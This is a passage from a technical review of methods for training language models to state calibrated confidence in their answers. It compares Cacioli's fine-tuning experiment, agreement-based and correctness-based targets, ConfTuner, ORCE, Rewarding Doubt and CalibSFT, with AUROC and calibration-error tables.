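The registered plan kept only the questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn to repeat wrong answers. The model got all ten samples right on 963 questions, all ten wrong on 729, and a mix of right and wrong on 308. The filter removed all 729 questions that the model always got wrong, which were the ones with a 5% target. Of the 1,107 that remained, 87% had a target of 95%, so the model could match most targets by always writing 95%.

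This version failed, and the registered rules required stopping. Cacioli then ran an unplanned version without the filter, keeping the other training settings the same.

| | Before training | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| Ceiling rate | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

As a control, Cacioli trained another copy on the same answers but shuffled the confidence targets among the questions. That copy's AUROC was 0.501, about chance. The improvement therefore depended on pairing the targets with the right questions, and practice at writing low numbers can't explain it.

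This is good evidence that the model learned something about its errors from the targets, but it comes from one model and one training run. The size of the gain is also unclear. The two AUROCs differ by 0.220, but the paper reports a gain of 0.168, with a 95% interval of 0.132 to 0.203, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

### Two confidence values and lower accuracy

The retrained model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated 5% and 77.1% of those it rated 95%. These figures imply a calibration error of about 0.18. Relabelling the two scores as 22% and 77% would remove most of that error, but a user would still have only one useful threshold. Accepting only the answers rated 95% would keep about half of all answers and raise accuracy from 49.7% to 77.1%.

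The targets probably explain much of this, since 85% of them were at one extreme or the other. The training method may have contributed too. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for reproducing the target text and takes no account of how close a wrong number is to the right one. In a case study from *LoVeC* (2025), which covers confidence in longer factual texts, for example, the model's most probable score after ordinary fine-tuning was plausible, but its next most probable scores were in no sensible order. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded scores for matching the facts, produced a more orderly scale.

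Accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 7.5 percentage points. It fell just as far with the filter, when the training examples contained only right answers, so learning from wrong answers is probably not the main reason. The drop also makes the gain in AUROC harder to interpret, because the model was rating partly different answers before and after training. Cacioli suggests training the model to reproduce its original answer and add a better confidence score.

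The gain was smaller on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, where AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Reported accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which is surprising after training on 2,000 trivia questions. The 77.4% figure matches 364 right answers out of 470 readable replies, and the shuffled control's 56.1% matches 37 out of 66. The control gave too few readable replies to show whether the targets caused the rise.

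### What an AUROC of 0.999 measures

The paper's "self-consistency" score counts how many of ten samples match the reference answer. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.999 for this score and concludes that the trained model recovered about 77.5% of this signal in a single reply. These figures are not for the agreement score discussed so far, which compares samples with one another without using an answer key.

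If all ten samples name Sydney as the capital of Australia, agreement is 100%, but the count of right answers is 0. Computing that count requires already knowing that Sydney is wrong. The AUROC of 0.999 therefore shows only that the model's main answer was nearly always right when most of its samples were right, and wrong when they were wrong. It doesn't show how well sampling detects errors when the correct answer is unknown.

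The figure of 77.5% is also misleading because it is 0.774 divided by 0.999, without first subtracting the chance level of 0.5 from both. The trained model recovered about 55% of the signal above chance.

Ordinary agreement among samples is a more useful comparison. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that agreement among ten samples from Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.713 on TriviaQA. The trained model's single number may rank answers better than agreement does, though the comparison is rough because the questions and prompts differed. A better ranking is possible because the answer key gave the trained model information that agreement lacks.

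### Agreement and correctness as training targets

The choice of confidence target matters most when every sample gives the same wrong answer. Suppose a model always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. Training on agreement between samples gives this question the highest target and teaches the model to be confident in its mistake, whereas training on the number of correct samples gives it the lowest target. The model may still fail to recognize similar errors on new questions, where it has no answer key, but the training doesn't reward confidence in them.

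Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of target on a much larger scale in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*. They drew 20 samples from Qwen2.5-7B for each of about 560,000 questions and trained a copy of the model to predict how much the samples agreed. They then trained it further on the share of right answers for 1,000 questions. The table shows AUROC on test questions from the same five sets.

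| Question set | Agreement itself | Trained on agreement | After 1,000 graded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.902 | 0.862 | 0.875 |
| Natural Questions | 0.807 | 0.779 | 0.824 |
| HotpotQA | 0.801 | 0.773 | 0.845 |
| ParaRel | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.843 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.554 | 0.544 | 0.821 |

The model trained on agreement did badly on the same datasets as agreement itself. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, both were close to chance, and the model improved only after it learned from graded answers. This pattern would appear if the samples often all gave the same wrong answer, though agreement can also be a poor guide for other reasons.

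Using fewer samples hardly affected the trained model. With two samples per question, agreement between them had an average AUROC of 0.680, but the model trained on that agreement reached 0.707, close to the 0.712 reached with 20 samples. Training on so many questions averages out random variation between samples, but not errors that the model makes every time.

Training on unlabelled agreement before the 1,000 graded questions still helped. It raised the average AUROC from 0.734, with the graded questions alone, to 0.844. On five question sets that weren't used in training, it raised the average from 0.773 to 0.845.

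However, Ni and colleagues added a component rather than training the model to write a number. The component reads the activations at the end of the question, before the model answers. Like Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe, it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

### Scoring the stated number directly

A researcher with graded answers can also skip repeated sampling altogether. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, took one answer to each of 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually need several facts. They then trained the model to lower a version of the Brier score:

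$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(v - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that the model writes the number $i$ on a scale from 0 to $N$, and $v$ is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Unlike the loss used in ordinary fine-tuning, this loss depends on how far each number is from the outcome.

One answer per question is enough because the outcomes average out over similar questions. If the model gets 70% of them right and always states a confidence $c$, its average loss is

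$$0.7(1-c)^2 + 0.3c^2 = 0.21 + (c-0.7)^2,$$

which is lowest at $c = 0.7$. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, because the best strategy is to state the true chance of being right.

The next table gives calibration error followed by AUROC. The models had not trained on TriviaQA or TruthfulQA.

| Model | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 / 0.688 | 0.190 / 0.602 | 0.377 / 0.543 |
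| With ConfTuner | 0.041 / 0.738 | 0.039 / 0.682 | 0.196 / 0.574 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 / 0.686 | 0.430 / 0.622 | 0.479 / 0.652 |
| With ConfTuner | 0.421 / 0.718 | 0.355 / 0.766 | 0.348 / 0.693 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 / 0.520 | 0.372 / 0.508 | 0.575 / 0.554 |
| With ConfTuner | 0.103 / 0.791 | 0.174 / 0.739 | 0.272 / 0.691 |

ConfTuner improved both measures for all three models on all three sets, although Qwen remained badly overconfident. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 0.4 to 2.4 points, much less than in Cacioli's experiment.

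Training on a different subject was less successful. When Li, Wu and colleagues trained Llama on school mathematics instead of HotpotQA, the model still learned to lower its confidence on trivia, and its calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.190 to 0.100. But it got no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.598 compared with the untrained model's 0.602.

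P(True) also ranked Llama's TriviaQA answers better than ConfTuner did, with an AUROC of 0.775 against 0.682, and required no training. Its calibration error, 0.231, was much higher than ConfTuner's. ConfTuner's advantage is that it gives a usable number in the same reply as the answer, without access to token probabilities.

In *ORCE*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) separate answering from stating confidence to avoid harming accuracy. The model first gives an answer, then is asked for its confidence in that fixed answer. They estimate each answer's chance of being right from several samples, then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for giving higher confidence to answers with higher estimates. They report better calibration and error detection on reasoning and factual tests, with accuracy largely preserved. Because the reward depends on the order of the confidence scores, it targets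 discrimination directly. But the order can only be as good as the estimates. If these came only from agreement between samples, wrong answers that every sample shared would still rank near the top.

### Getting the model to try lower numbers

Other reinforcement-learning methods score the stated confidence directly. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) uses a logarithmic scoring rule on factual questions. Its penalty for a wrong answer is about five times as large at 99% confidence as at 60%, compared with 2.7 times under the Brier score.

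A confidence ceiling makes this kind of training harder, because the model gets feedback only on the numbers it writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies to mathematics problems. They also showed that the training signal for each number is proportional to the model's probability of writing it. A model that almost never writes 30% therefore learns very little about when 30% is appropriate.

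Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They draw 50 answers to each question and set each answer's confidence target halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and that answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, the share is 40%, so each right answer gets a target of 70% and each wrong one 20%. The targets still average 40%, but training on them also teaches the model to separate right and wrong answers to the same question.

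CalibSFT also addresses both problems in Cacioli's experiment. Since 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, Wang, Luo and colleagues drew equal numbers of examples for each target value. They kept the wrong answers but trained the model only on the confidence numbers attached to them, so it could learn to state low confidence without learning to repeat the mistakes.

Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics and tested on eight other datasets, including TriviaQA and PopQA. RLCR, an existing method, rewards correct answers and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from the reward.

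| Training | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.469 | 0.657 | 45.4% |
| CalibSFT only | 0.255 | 0.612 | 46.4% |
| RLCR only | 0.312 | 0.694 | 44.0% |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.182 | 0.713 | 45.7% |

On these unfamiliar questions, fine-tuning alone improved calibration but made the ranking worse. Adding reinforcement learning improved both, and CalibSFT followed by Rewarding Doubt gave the best AUROC, 0.739. However, this combination was trained with an answer key, and its average calibration error of 0.189 was too high for a user to treat the stated confidence as the chance of being right.
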